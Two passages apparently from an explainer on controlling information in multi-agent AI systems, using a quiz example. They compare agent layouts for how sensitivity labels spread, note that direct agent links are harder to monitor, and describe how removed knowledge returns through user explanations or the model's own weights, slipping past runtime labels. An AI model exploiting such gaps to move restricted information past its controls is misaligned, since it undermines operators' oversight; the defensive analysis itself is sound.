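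Labels spread furthest when every message went through a central agent. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls under the strict label was about 5 percentage points higher with this layout than with direct links. In the quiz, the specialist should therefore write to the screen and the memory directly. But direct links between every pair of agents are harder to monitor, because 5 agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Gregory and colleagues also found that it helps to give the sensitive tools to only a few agents, as the quiz does with its specialist. No layout stopped the spread completely, so an operator still has to release some results, such as the totals.

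The contestants' chat is harder to close. A contestant can explain queen excluders to the planner, just as a user can explain tigers. The runtime can clear the planner's context between contestants, so one contestant's explanation doesn't carry over to the next, and it can filter the planner's replies for beekeeping terms.

Removed knowledge can also return through the planner's own weights. GRAM leaves some knowledge of a restricted subject in the shared weights, and a model that has learned about insects in general can work out a lot about bees. If a contestant asks why a hive needs only one queen, the planner may answer correctly from its knowledge of ants, and the runtime will label the reply "public".
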